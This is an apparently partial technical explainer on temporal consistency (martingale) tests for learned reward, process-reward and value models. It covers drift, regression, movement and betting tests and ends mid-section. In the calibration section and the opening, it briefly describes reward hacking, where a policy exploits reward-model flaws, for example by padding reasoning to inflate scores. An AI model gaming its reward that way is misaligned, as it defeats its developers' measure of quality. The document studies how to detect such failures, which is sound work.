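# Temporal consistency checks for learned reward and value models

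## Scoring finished and unfinished answers

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number meant to measure how good the answer is. Developers of large language models use these scores to train chatbots and to choose among candidate answers. Some also score half-written answers to decide which ones should get more computing time. The score of a half-written answer is a forecast of how good the answer will be once a language model has finished it. Someone who expects to raise a forecast later should raise it now, so a good forecast should not, on average, rise or fall as the answer grows. Researchers call this property temporal consistency, and a temporal consistency check measures how far a model departs from it.

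Such checks are appealing partly because they only compare a model's score at one point with its scores a step later. They don't need a known correct answer or a human judge, one of which is usually required to find out whether a score is right. It is less clear what a failed check means. It may show that a model's probabilities are wrong, and it may be an early sign that a language model in training has started to exploit flaws in its reward.

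### Learning a score from preferences

Most reward models learn from comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, points out that people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. It gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback. Asked who the South African president is, one language model answered "Jacob Zuma", while another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The second answer was preferred. Training data consist of many such triples of a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂.

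To turn triples into scores, developers borrow a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each answer a score r and sets the probability that a judge prefers the first answer to

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two answers have equal scores, the model gives each a probability of 0.5 of being preferred. A one-point lead raises that probability to 0.73, and a two-point lead raises it to 0.88. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the model's probability for the choice the judge made. The loss is 0.13 when the preferred answer leads by two points and 2.13 when the rejected answer does, so training raises the preferred answer's score relative to the rejected one's. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score changes none of them, and a score of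 3.2 means nothing by itself.

Language models write text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. In the standard design described in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), engineers add a small layer to a trained language model to convert its internal state into a single number. They read that number at the last token, which is often a special end-of-text marker. The same layer could also produce a number at every earlier token, because the network computes its state at each position using only the tokens up to that position. The Bradley–Terry loss uses only the final number, so training does not directly constrain the earlier ones, which Nikulkov (2026) describes as noise in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*.

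### Outcome, process and value models

A prefix is the prompt plus the part of the answer written so far. Models that score prefixes differ in what they learn from, and the names for them are somewhat inconsistent.

An outcome reward model learns only from labels on finished answers, such as whether the final result of a mathematics problem matches the answer key. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term for any model that scores a complete response, including models trained on preferences. The textbook keeps the term for a narrower design, in which training copies the finished answer's label onto every token and the network learns to output, at each token, the probability that the answer will be correct. The difference matters here because a network of the narrower design has learnt to forecast from unfinished answers, while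 a Bradley–Terry model has learnt to score finished ones.

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of an unfinished answer, such as one line of a derivation. Liu, Xu and colleagues sort PRMs by what their labels mean. Correctness labels record whether a step is sound. The best-known source of these labels is the PRM800K dataset, in which human annotators judged each step. Value labels record how likely a step is to lead to a correct final answer. Developers usually estimate them by sampling several continuations from that step, called rollouts, and counting how many succeed. The two kinds of label can disagree. For example, restating the given equation is correct but may not improve the chance of solving it. It is debatable whether a PRM built on correctness labels should behave as a forecast at all, and this is discussed in the comparison of PRMs with sampled continuations.

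A value model predicts the expected final reward from a prefix, assuming a particular language model will write the rest. Its training targets come from rollouts of the language model being trained, so they change as that model changes, whereas an outcome reward model learns from labels fixed in advance.

| Model | Learns from | Meaning of its score on a prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on preferences | Which of two finished answers the judge preferred | None that training enforces |
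| Outcome reward model with an output at every token | Right-or-wrong labels on finished answers | Chance of a correct ending, for whichever models wrote the training answers |
| PRM with correctness labels | Judgements of single steps | Whether the reasoning is sound so far |
| PRM with value labels | Success rates of rollouts | Chance of a correct ending, for the model that wrote the rollouts |
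| Value model | Rewards earned by the current language model | Expected final reward for that language model |

### What prefix scores are for

Search is the most direct use of prefix scores. A language model proposes several next steps, a scorer ranks the resulting prefixes, and the search program extends the promising ones and drops the rest. According to *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025), most systems search step by step because searching token by token takes too much computation. *Value-Guided Search for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) applies its value model to whole blocks of text and gives another reason to score less often, warning that an imperfect value model's errors may cascade if it is consulted at every token.

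Early stopping is a simpler way to save computation. In a common method called best-of-N, a language model writes N answers to the same prompt, and the one that a reward model scores highest is kept. The algorithm in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (2024) scores the answers during generation and stops generating the weak ones. In one illustrative case, stopping at the right moment would have kept the best answer and saved about 85.5% of the tokens, but the threshold was based on the best answer's own partial score, which nobody knows in advance. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) reports a correlation between partial and full scores of about 0.78 after 32 tokens and above 0.90 after 64. These figures are encouraging for ranking, but they don't measure how close partial scores are to full scores, because a correlation stays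 the same if every partial score is too high by the same amount.

In training, prefix scores serve to assign credit. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm that adjusts a language model so as to raise its reward. The reward arrives when the answer is complete, perhaps several hundred tokens after the choice that decided it. PPO therefore trains a value model alongside the language model and computes for each token an advantage, which in its simplest form is

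advantage = reward at this token + V(prefix after the token) − V(prefix before it).

When the reward in the middle of an answer is zero, a token's advantage is the change in value. A token that raises the value from 0.5 to 0.7 has an advantage of 0.2, and PPO makes that token more likely. If a value model's scores tend to rise whatever the language model writes, tokens get positive advantages even when they don't improve the answer. Algorithms without a value model give every token in an answer the same advantage. Many implementations also subtract a small penalty at each token for diverging from the original language model, so the reward in the middle of an answer is not exactly zero, and the value model predicts the reward after these penalties.

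### The continuation policy

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here it is a language model choosing tokens, and the continuation policy is the model assumed to write the rest of the answer. A prefix has a value only relative to a continuation policy. For example, if a proof stops halfway with the hard part still to come, a strong model may finish it nine times in ten and a weak model almost never, so the same text has a value of 0.9 under the strong model and close to zero under the weak one. Vidyasagar (2023), in *A Tutorial Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, explains more generally that a decision process has no definite probabilities of moving from one state to the next until a policy is fixed. Fixing the policy determines those probabilities and the rewards that go with them, and therefore the value of every state.

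This means the label "value of a prefix" can mislead in practice. A model trained on a fixed dataset learns values for whatever mixture of writers produced the dataset. As Nikulkov notes, the relevant policy then shifts during reinforcement learning, because training changes the language model that writes the continuations. The sampling temperature, which controls how random each token choice is, also changes the policy, even with the same network.

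### Calibration and reward hacking

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match the observed frequencies among cases that received the same prediction. For example, if a calibrated model gives each of a thousand prefixes a 0.7 chance of ending in a correct answer, about 700 of them will.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score under a learned reward but does not improve, or even worsens, what the reward was meant to measure. If a PRM overrates long steps, a language model can earn a higher score by padding its reasoning. Liu, Shi and Sun describe the usual precaution, a penalty that keeps the policy close to the language model it started from. The penalty limits the damage by giving the policy less room to find such weaknesses, but it does not show where they are.

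A model's calibration depends on the distribution of cases it is measured on. In reward hacking, the policy moves towards cases where the model's scores are wrong. A model can therefore be well calibrated on the answers its developers tested and still be easy to exploit.

### The central identity

Suppose that the only reward R comes at the end and that later rewards count as much as earlier ones. The value of a prefix is then the average of R over all the ways in which the continuation policy might finish the answer. One can take this average in two stages: first over the next token, and then, for each possible next token, over everything that could follow it. The inner average is by definition the value of the longer prefix. So

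V(prefix) = E[V(next prefix)], and V(finished answer) = R.

E is the average over next tokens, weighted by their probabilities under the continuation policy. The argument also holds if whole steps replace tokens. The second equation is necessary because a model that returned 0.5 for every text would satisfy the first.

In reinforcement learning, the identity above is called a Bellman equation. Vidyasagar proves the general version, in which the value of a state equals its immediate reward plus a discount factor times the average value of the next state. Setting the immediate reward to zero and the discount factor to one gives the identity. Textbook proofs often need a discount factor below one to keep infinite sums of reward finite. Answers end, so their sums are finite without discounting, and training from human feedback usually leaves it out.

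Probability theorists call this condition the martingale property. A martingale is a sequence whose expected next value, given everything known so far, equals its current value, like a gambler's fortune in a fair game. Successive best forecasts of one fixed quantity always form a martingale. They change as new information arrives, but the forecaster's current information gives no reason to expect them to rise or fall on average.

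The idea of learning from this condition is old. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, imagined a weatherman who estimates each day the chance of rain on Saturday. If he gives 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, a temporal-difference method raises its prediction for days like Monday at once, without waiting for Saturday. Sutton, who traced the approach back to Samuel's checkers program of 1959, showed that the final error of a forecast is the sum of the later changes in it:

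R − V₀ = (V₁ − V₀) + (V₂ − V₁) + … + (R − V_last).

Each bracket is a temporal-difference (TD) error, which is the change in score on one observed transition plus any reward received there. The Bellman error is the average TD error over all possible next steps from the same prefix. A consistent model makes TD errors constantly, but its Bellman error is zero everywhere. Maystre, Barello and colleagues (2025) applied this condition to classifiers that read a text token by token in *Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency*. They credit Sutton's work and state that any calibrated predictor should satisfy the condition, though that claim depends on how strictly one defines calibration.

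### A two-branch example

Suppose that a language model answers a problem and earns a reward of 1 for a correct result and 0 otherwise. Its first step is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4. After A it goes on to succeed with probability 0.8, and after B with probability 0.3. The prompt is therefore worth

0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60.

A value model that outputs 0.60 before the first step, 0.8 after step A and 0.3 after step B is consistent if A has probability 0.6 and B has probability 0.4. The score rises by 0.20 after A and falls by 0.30 after B, so the average change is 0.6 × 0.20 − 0.4 × 0.30 = 0. When an answer that began with A is finished, the score rises from 0.8 to 1 in four cases out of five and drops to 0 in the fifth, so the average change is also zero.

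Suppose a second model outputs 0.75 for the prompt and the same 0.8 and 0.3 after the first step. Its score rises by 0.05 after A and falls by 0.45 after B. The average change is 0.03 − 0.18 = −0.15, so the model violates the identity by 0.15 at the prompt. Over many prompts of this kind, it would predict a 75% success rate when the actual rate is 60%. A single run that began with A would not reveal the error, because the score would move only from 0.75 to 0.8. The consistent model's score would jump by four times as much in the same run. Whether the scores in one run change smoothly or jump is therefore not evidence about consistency. The identity concerns the average over both branches, so statistical tests of it need many transitions or several samples from one prefix.

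The result of the check also depends on the scale. Many models work internally with log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The log-odds of 0.8 and 0.3 are 1.39 and −0.85, with a weighted average of 0.49, while the log-odds of 0.60 are 0.41. The first model would therefore appear to fail a check on this scale, even though its forecasts of success are correct.

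The second model's figure of 0.75 would be exactly right for a language model that chose A nine times in ten, with the same success rates afterwards, because 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. A violation of 0.15 may therefore mean that the value model has misjudged the prompt, or that the check sampled the next step from a different policy than the one the value model had learnt to predict.

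## The tests and how to run them

If a model is temporally consistent, nothing that an observer knows when scoring a prefix predicts whether the next score will on average be higher or lower. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, an economics paper on how people revise their beliefs, use this requirement in the form

E[f × (V(next prefix) − V(prefix))] = 0,

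where f is any quantity computed from the prefix and the scores so far. Economists call f an instrument. Setting f to 1 tests whether scores drift up or down, and setting it to the present score tests whether high scores tend to rise further. A test detects only violations that are correlated with its f, so the same model can pass one test and fail another on the same data. The formulas in this section assume that the only reward comes at the end. If training subtracts a penalty at each token, the tester adds that token's reward to the change in score.

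### Branching from one prefix

The most direct test estimates the Bellman error of a single prefix. The tester samples K next steps from the continuation policy, scores the K longer prefixes and computes

B = (V₁ + V₂ + … + V_K)/K − V(prefix).

The standard error is the standard deviation of the K scores divided by √K. In the two-branch example, the next score has a standard deviation of 0.245, so the standard error with 100 samples is about 0.025. The overoptimistic model, which scored the prompt 0.75, has a violation of 0.15, about six times the standard error. A violation of 0.01 would need about 2,400 samples to reach two standard errors.

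When the steps are single tokens, the tester can often avoid sampling. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, so a tester with access to those probabilities can score the most likely tokens and average the scores, weighted by probability.

Branching needs the scorer and the continuation policy but no answer key. Unlike tests that pool many answers, it can locate a violation at a particular prefix, but it needs separate samples for each prefix.

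A consistent score also equals the expected score several steps later, so the same idea can be tested over longer spans. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) did this with language models that predict from examples in their prompt. In one experiment, they gave a model 50 outcomes of a biased coin and sampled many continuations of the list. If the model's predictions form a martingale, the average outcome should be the same at the first new position as at later ones, and the difference between two later outcomes should be uncorrelated with the outcome that preceded them. To judge which deviations were too large, the researchers put an exact Bayesian model through the same procedure and computed 95% intervals for its results. Most language models stayed within these intervals when the continuations were 25 outcomes long, but they fell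 outside more often at 100 outcomes.

Falck and colleagues expected long continuations to be a problem. If a model departs from correct updating with probability p at each step, it does so at least once in m steps with probability 1 − (1 − p)^m. For p = 0.01, that is 22% after 25 steps and 63% after 100. A test over many steps therefore measures accumulated small errors, and testers should report the number of steps with the result.

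### Average drift by position

A drift test uses ordinary answers without branching. The tester scores each answer at every step and averages the change at each position t over all N answers:

D_t = (1/N) × sum over answers of (V_{t+1} − V_t).

For a consistent model, every D_t is zero apart from sampling error. The test is based on the Doob decomposition, which *Martingale Foresight Sampling* (2026) uses to value reasoning steps. The decomposition splits any sequence of scores with finite means uniquely into its starting value, a martingale, and a predictable part whose next change is determined by what has happened so far. D_t estimates the average change in the predictable part at position t.

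Keeping the positions separate helps because a violation may affect only some of them. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports preliminary experiments in which a language model sampled reasoning paths for school mathematics and graduate-level science questions. The paper tracked the average internal representation of the paths as a stand-in for the model's beliefs. The departure from martingale behaviour appeared in the initial steps, so averaging over whole paths would have diluted it.

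If the sequence ends with the true outcome, the last change shows whether late scores were too high or too low on average. If it ends with the model's own score for the finished answer, the test needs no answer key, but it cannot detect a model that overrates prefixes and finished answers by the same amount. The test also misses errors that cancel across answers. For example, if a value model rated easy prompts 0.1 too high and an equal number of hard prompts 0.1 too low, the average change would be zero. Running the test separately on groups of prompts chosen in advance, such as topics, catches some of these errors.

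### Regressing the change on the present score

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, look for a relation between the present score and the change that follows. They fit the line

change = β₀ + β₁ × present score + error

by ordinary least squares and use the slope β₁ as their measure. If the scores form a martingale, the true slope is zero and the estimate approaches zero as the sample grows. The data are pairs of an earlier and a later score from many answers, again without an answer key.

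A positive slope means high scores tend to rise, and low scores to fall, relative to the average change. With a slope of 0.1, a prefix that scores 0.3 above the average gains 0.03 more than an average one. Either the earlier scores were too cautious or the later ones are too extreme. He et al., who study the opinions language models express while reasoning, interpret a positive slope as entrenchment, where reasoning strengthens the initial opinion whatever the evidence. A negative slope means high scores tend to fall back and low ones to recover, as they would if the scorer overreacted to the latest step.

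A drift that is the same at every score appears in β₀ and not in the slope, so the tester should check both coefficients. The slope can also miss a curved pattern, such as middling scores rising while high and low scores fall. To find such patterns, the tester can sort prefixes into bands by present score and average the change within each band. This is close to a test of Bellman calibration, which the next section defines.

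Other quantities can replace the present score. For example, a tester who suspects that a PRM overrates long steps can use the length of the latest step. If a long step has inflated the score, the score should fall back later, when the padding turns out not to have helped, so the slope on length would be negative.

Random noise in the present score pushes the slope down. Suppose the tester records V + e instead of V, where e is an independent error with variance σ². The error enters the present score with a plus sign and the change with a minus sign. Even if the true scores are perfectly consistent, the covariance between the two is then −σ², and the slope is

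β₁ = −σ² / (Var(V) + σ²).

If the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope is −0.01/0.05 = −0.2, so a perfect forecaster would appear to overreact badly.

Noise of this kind arises when the tester estimates values from a few rollouts, or when a second language model scores the text. He and colleagues used such a judge, and its scores correlated at 0.72 to 0.88 with those of other judges, two of them human. If two judges made independent errors of equal size, a correlation of 0.75 would mean that a quarter of the variance was noise, which would give a false slope of −0.25. The real bias is probably smaller, because a judge is likely to make similar errors on consecutive steps, and shared errors cancel in the difference. Noise cannot explain the mostly positive slopes in that study, because it makes slopes more negative.

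The remedy is to measure the present score twice with independent noise, for instance from two separate sets of rollouts. One measurement goes into the change and the other into the right-hand side of the regression, so the errors no longer produce a covariance between the two sides. A reward model that always gives the same text the same score doesn't need a second measurement. Its erratic errors are part of the score, so a negative slope they cause is a genuine violation.

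### Movement and uncertainty

A consistent forecast of a yes-or-no outcome must change by a definite amount, on average, before the outcome is known. Augenblick and Rabin turn this fact into a test. Let p₀, p₁, …, p_T be a martingale of probabilities that ends at 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Each squared change expands to

(p_{t+1} − p_t)² = p_{t+1}² − p_t² − 2p_t(p_{t+1} − p_t).

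The last term averages to zero, because p_t is already known and the expected change is zero. When the remaining terms are added up over all steps, the intermediate squares cancel and leave E[p_T²] − p₀². Since p_T is either 0 or 1, it equals its own square, and its expected value is p₀. Therefore

E[sum of squared changes] = p₀ − p₀² = p₀(1 − p₀).

Augenblick and Rabin call the sum of squared changes "movement" and p(1 − p) "uncertainty". The result holds whether the information arrives in many small pieces or all at once.

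The consistent model in the two-branch example starts at 0.60, so its expected movement should be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. On the first step, the score rises by 0.2 after A and falls by 0.3 after B, which contributes 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.09 = 0.06. The final step contributes 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 after A and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 after B, for a weighted average of 0.18. The total matches the expected 0.24. The overoptimistic model moves by 0.0825 on the first step and 0.18 on the last. Its total of 0.2625 is 40% more than the 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 expected from its starting score.

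The test also works on parts of answers. On any single transition, movement minus the reduction in uncertainty equals

(2p_t − 1)(p_t − p_{t+1}),

so the instrument is 2p_t − 1. The tester averages this quantity over many transitions and divides by its standard error. A positive average means that forecasts tend to move back towards 0.5. In the cases that Augenblick and Rabin analyse, this happens when forecasters overreact to new evidence or neglect what they knew before. Forecasters who underreact to new evidence, or give their earlier opinion too much weight, usually produce a negative average.

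When the forecast is 0.5, the instrument is zero, so the test shows no violation. If the overoptimistic model had scored the prompt 0.50, its Bellman error there would have been 0.10, but its movement would have been 0.07 + 0.18 = 0.25, which equals the uncertainty of a 0.5 forecast.

Augenblick and Rabin compared several tests on simulated forecasters, who received a series of signals, each right three times in four. The table gives the share of simulations in which each test rejected the forecaster at the 5% level, with 100 sequences of forecasts per simulation. The autocorrelation test uses the previous change as its instrument.

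| Forecaster's fault | Movement test | Autocorrelation test | Drift test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives each new signal too little weight | 63% | 14% | 8% |
| Gives each new signal too much weight | 62% | 14% | 3% |
| Partly neglects earlier evidence | 70% | 24% | 3% |
| Gives the earlier opinion too much weight | 100% | 87% | 10% |
| Starts at 0.6 when 0.5 is right | 6% | 6% | 52% |

The movement test does much better on the first four faults and hardly better than chance on the last. The drift test fails on the first four because both outcomes were equally likely in the simulations, so upward and downward errors cancelled. A value model that is too optimistic about every prompt resembles the forecaster who starts at 0.6, while one that overreacts to each reasoning step resembles the forecaster in the second row. It therefore makes sense to run both tests, which use the same data.

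The movement test relies on probabilities lying between 0 and 1. Augenblick and Rabin prove that when forecasts are of a quantity with no known limits, any sequence of forecasts, however erratic, is very likely under some process. An ordinary reward model's score has no known limits. If the score is consistent, its expected movement equals the variance of the final score given the starting prefix, which the tester would have to estimate from rollouts. If final scores are known to lie between a and b, the expected movement of a consistent score is at most (b − V₀)(V₀ − a).

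Noise also inflates the measured excess. Independent errors with variance σ² add 2σ² per transition. Errors with a standard deviation of only 0.05 therefore add 0.25 over fifty transitions, which equals the total expected movement of a forecast that starts at 0.5.

### Monitoring scores as they arrive

The tests so far assume that the tester collects a sample and analyses it once. An engineer watching a value model during training would want to check repeatedly, and repeating an ordinary test at the 5% level produces false alarms much more than 5% of the time. A betting process avoids this. The tester starts with an imaginary wealth of 1 and bets on the direction of each change:

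K₀ = 1, K_t = K_{t−1} × (1 + λ_t d_t).

Here d_t is the next change in score and λ_t is the bet, which the tester must choose before seeing that change. A positive bet gains if the score rises, and a negative one gains if it falls. *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) uses this formula with both d_t and λ_t between −1 and 1, a range that suits changes in a probability.

If the scores are consistent, the expected change is zero and no betting strategy makes money on average. Wealth is then itself a martingale, called a test martingale, and it never becomes negative. Ville's inequality, which *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) traces to Jean Ville's work of 1939, limits the chance that it ever becomes large:

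P(K_t reaches 1/α at any time) ≤ α.

For a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the alarm goes off when wealth reaches 20, and for 1%, when it reaches 100. Markov's inequality gives the same bound for a single time chosen in advance, and *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) describes Ville's inequality as extending this bound to all times at once. The tester can therefore check the wealth after every transition and stop at any time.

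Suppose the tester bets −1 on the first step of each new prompt like the one in the two-branch example. Under the overoptimistic model, wealth is multiplied by 0.95 after step A and by 1.45 after step B. The logarithm of wealth grows by 0.118 per prompt on average, so wealth reaches 20 after about 25 prompts. With a smaller bet of −0.5, this takes about 45 prompts. A bet in the wrong direction loses money and in practice never raises the alarm.

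A tester who doesn't know the direction can split the initial wealth between a strategy that bets on rises and one that bets on falls, since their combined wealth is still a test martingale. The size of the bet can also adapt to the data. In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) set the bet to the sum of past payoffs divided by one plus the sum of their squares, restricted to between 0 and 0.5, so it stays small until a trend appears.

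Lee and colleagues use betting to decide when a language model should stop reasoning. One process bets that a signal, such as how long the model's provisional answer has stayed the same, is above its slow-moving average. When the process's wealth reaches the threshold, the program accepts the provisional answer. A second process bets that the signal is declining, and if this process's wealth reaches the threshold, the program gives up on the problem. The guarantee limits false alarms about trends in the signal, but not how often the accepted answer is wrong. The same limitation applies to alarms about a reward model's scores.

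An alarm may also have several causes. Ng and Ciletti, in *Martingale Tests for Model Misspecification in Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, run several bets side by side on an algorithm that predicts a sequence of symbols. One bet wins if successive prediction errors are correlated, which indicates that the algorithm has missed a dependence over time. They warn that a flexible enough bet wins if the predictor is flawed, but also if the data source has changed. Reinforcement learning has the same ambiguity, because the continuation policy changes during training.

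The threshold of 1/α is somewhat cautious, because wealth that changes in jumps can overshoot it, and the true false-alarm rate is then below α. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives the example of a nominal 5% test whose true rate is 3.2%, and derives lower thresholds that still keep the false-alarm rate at or below α.

### Smooth scores are not necessarily consistent

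Some researchers measure temporal consistency by how little the score changes from step to step. In *TDRM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM with temporal-difference learning and compared it with a conventional one. The new model had a lower average absolute TD error (0.174 versus 0.281), and its score changed less sharply between neighbouring steps (0.274 versus 0.333). Zhang and colleagues take both results as signs of better consistency. The new model improved search and may well be better, but neither number establishes that it is more consistent.

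A model that scores every prefix 0.60 has no TD errors until the outcome arrives. In the two-branch example, it gives the same score after step A as after step B, and its Bellman errors just before the end are 0.20 and −0.30. The perfect model, by contrast, has an average absolute TD error of 0.24 on the first step. By the movement result, the squared changes in a consistent forecast that starts at 0.60 and ends at the outcome must total 0.24 on average, so a drop in TD error before the end may only mean that the model's scores change later.

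Nikulkov reports a real case in which tiny changes at each token added up to a large difference. ImplicitPRM, a type of reward model that derives token scores from the probabilities of two language models, had a mean squared change per token that rounded to 0.00 at all six sizes of the Qwen3 model he tested. The mean squared distance between its intermediate and final scores was between 4.78 and 14.67.

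He also shows that training for smoothness does not in general give a martingale. If an algorithm jointly minimises all the squared differences between successive scores, each intermediate score settles halfway between the previous score and the expected next one. For example, if the previous score is 0.6 and the expected next score is 0.8, the intermediate score is 0.7, but consistency requires 0.8. The algorithm does produce a martingale if it works backwards from the end and treats each later score as a fixed target.

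### Squared errors need two samples

Squaring TD errors causes a related problem even when the aim is to measure Bellman error. Nikulkov's proof contains the decomposition

E[(TD error)²] = variance of the next score + (Bellman error)²,

where both averages are over next steps from the same prefix. The variance is there even if the model is perfect. At the prompt in the two-branch example, the consistent model has a mean squared TD error of 0.06, all of it variance. The overoptimistic model has 0.0825, of which only 0.15² = 0.0225 comes from the violation. A comparison of mean squared TD errors therefore favours models whose scores vary little, whether or not they are consistent.

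The solution is to sample two next steps independently from the same prefix and multiply their TD errors. The noise averages out across such pairs, so the average product is the squared Bellman error. For the overoptimistic model, the product is 0.0025 if both samples are A, −0.0225 if they differ and 0.2025 if both are B. These cases have probabilities 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16, so the weighted average is 0.0225. Reinforcement learning researchers call the need for two samples the double-sampling problem, because many environments don't allow a return to an earlier state to sample again. With text it is easy to restart from a saved prefix, but a dataset with one continuation per prefix lacks the second sample.

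In branching tests with more samples, squaring the average of eight TD errors still adds one eighth of their variance to the result, about 0.0075 in this example. Averaging the products of all distinct pairs of errors removes this bias.

### Sorting answers by their outcome

Plotting average scores separately for answers that turned out right and wrong makes even a perfect forecast look biased. In the two-branch example, 80% of successful answers began with step A, so their average score after the first step is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70, up 0.10 from the prompt's 0.60. Only 30% of failed answers began with A, and their average score falls by 0.15 to 0.45. Weighting these changes by group size gives 0.6 × 0.10 − 0.4 × 0.15 = 0, so there is no drift overall.

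Augenblick and Rabin give a more striking example of this pattern. A politician will win an election if they go three weeks without a gaffe and lose otherwise, and the chance of a gaffe is 1/2 each week. The correct forecast for every winner is 1/8, then 1/4, then 1/2, then 1. An observer who studied only winners would conclude that the forecaster had been too pessimistic every time.

*PACR* (2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. The probability a model gave to the correct answer, measured after each reasoning step, rose more consistently in attempts that ended correctly. This may help identify useful steps, but it is not evidence of temporal inconsistency, because accurate forecasts would show the same pattern.

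A tester may select cases using only information that was available when the model scored the prefix. This includes the current score, the topic and the number of steps so far. Dropping answers that later reached the length limit can bias the test, because if most of those answers were failures, the remaining scores will drift upwards even when the model is perfect.

### Scale, sampling and sample size

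The tester must also decide in advance whether to test probabilities or log-odds (logits), since the consistent model in the two-branch example passes on probabilities but fails on log-odds. In special cases, a step can be fair on both scales. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's examples, a forecast of 1/2 moves to 1/4 or 3/4 with equal chances, which leaves both the average probability and the average log-odds unchanged. But forecasts cannot stay fair on both scales all the way to a right-or-wrong outcome, since the log-odds of 0 and 1 are infinite.

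The tests should use the scale on which the model is supposed to forecast an average. For a value model that predicts the chance of a correct answer, that scale is probability. If the target is the average final score of a Bradley–Terry reward model, the tester should compare raw scores, because converting them to probabilities would test a different forecast.

The next steps must be sampled from the continuation policy specified for the test, with the same temperature, system prompt and length limit. Sampling programs often discard unlikely tokens, which also changes the policy. If the data come from another policy and both sets of probabilities are known, the tester can weight each sample by its probability under the specified policy divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. Suppose A scores 0.8 and B scores 0.3, and the samples contain them in proportions of 0.6 and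 0.4, while the specified policy chooses A with probability 0.9. The weights are 1.5 for A and 0.25 for B, and the weighted average score is 0.6 × 1.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. For steps of many tokens, the ratios multiply and a few samples can dominate the average.

Prefixes of the same answer are not independent evidence. If a tester compares each of 50 prefixes with the final outcome, all 50 differences include the same change from the last prefix to the outcome. A hundred answers then give 5,000 differences but only 100 outcomes, and a standard error that treats the differences as independent may be too small by a factor of up to about seven. Changes over single steps cause less trouble because they are uncorrelated if the model is consistent. But to estimate the size of a violation, the tester still has to allow for errors shared by answers to the same prompt. The usual method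 is to cluster standard errors by prompt, with all of a prompt's answers and prefixes in one cluster.

Rare large drops can make a test unreliable even when its standard errors account for clusters. Suppose a proof has 100 steps, each with a small chance of a fatal mistake, and succeeds half the time. As long as no mistake occurs, the correct forecast rises from 0.5 to 1 by about 0.005 per step. In a single successful proof, all 100 changes are positive, so an ordinary test of the mean would strongly reject a perfect forecaster. Augenblick and Rabin suggest, based on simulations, using their movement test only when the total movement in the data is at least 3. Answers that start at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each on average, so the tester would need at least 12 of them, however many tokens each contains.

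## What passing or failing a test proves

Consistency tests compare a model's scores with each other, but people who use the scores want to know whether they are accurate. Consistency and accuracy are related by simple addition.

### Adding up Bellman errors

Sutton's identity splits the error of a forecast, R − V(prefix), into the TD errors observed on the way to the end. Now average both sides over all the ways in which the continuation policy might finish the answer. The left side becomes the true value of the prefix minus its score. On the right, each TD error averages to the Bellman error of the prefix where it starts. With B for the Bellman error, the result is

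true value − V(prefix) = E[B(prefix) + B(next prefix) + … + B(last prefix)].

The last Bellman error compares the score just before the end with the reward R. Without discounting, a prefix's score is therefore too low by the expected sum of the Bellman errors from that prefix to the end. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) proves a version with discounting, in which later errors count for less.

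In the two-branch example, the overoptimistic model has a Bellman error of −0.15 at the prompt and none afterwards. Its score for the prompt is 0.15 too high, and its scores after the first step are correct.

If every Bellman error is zero, including the last, every score equals the true value for the reward R. No practical test can establish this, because it would have to cover every prefix the policy can reach. Small errors may also add up. If a value model has a Bellman error of −0.0005 at each of 1,000 tokens, its first score is 0.5 too high. A branching test at a single prefix would probably miss such a small error, but a drift test on many answers could find it.

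A consistency test can detect a constant offset only at the last transition, when the reward arrives. Suppose a model adds 0.10 to the correct score of every unfinished answer and outputs 0.70 for the prompt, 0.90 after step A and 0.40 after step B. If step A has probability 0.6 and step B has probability 0.4, the average score after the first step is 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.40 = 0.70, the same as the prompt's score. The Bellman error is −0.10 on both branches once the reward arrives, so a test that leaves out the reward can miss the offset.

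When a test finds a violation, at least one score is wrong, but it may not be the score of the prefix under test. Suppose a model correctly scores the prompt 0.60 and step B 0.30, but scores step A 0.90 instead of 0.80. If step A has probability 0.6 and step B has probability 0.4, the average next score is 0.66, so the prompt fails by 0.06 although its score is right. In general, a violation of size b means that the score of the prefix, or of at least one of its possible successors, is wrong by at least b/2.

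### How small Bellman errors hide large value errors

For a single step, the identity can be rearranged as

B(prefix) = E[value error of the next prefix] − value error of the prefix.

The Bellman error therefore measures how the value error changes from one step to the next. Two large value errors with the same sign cancel.

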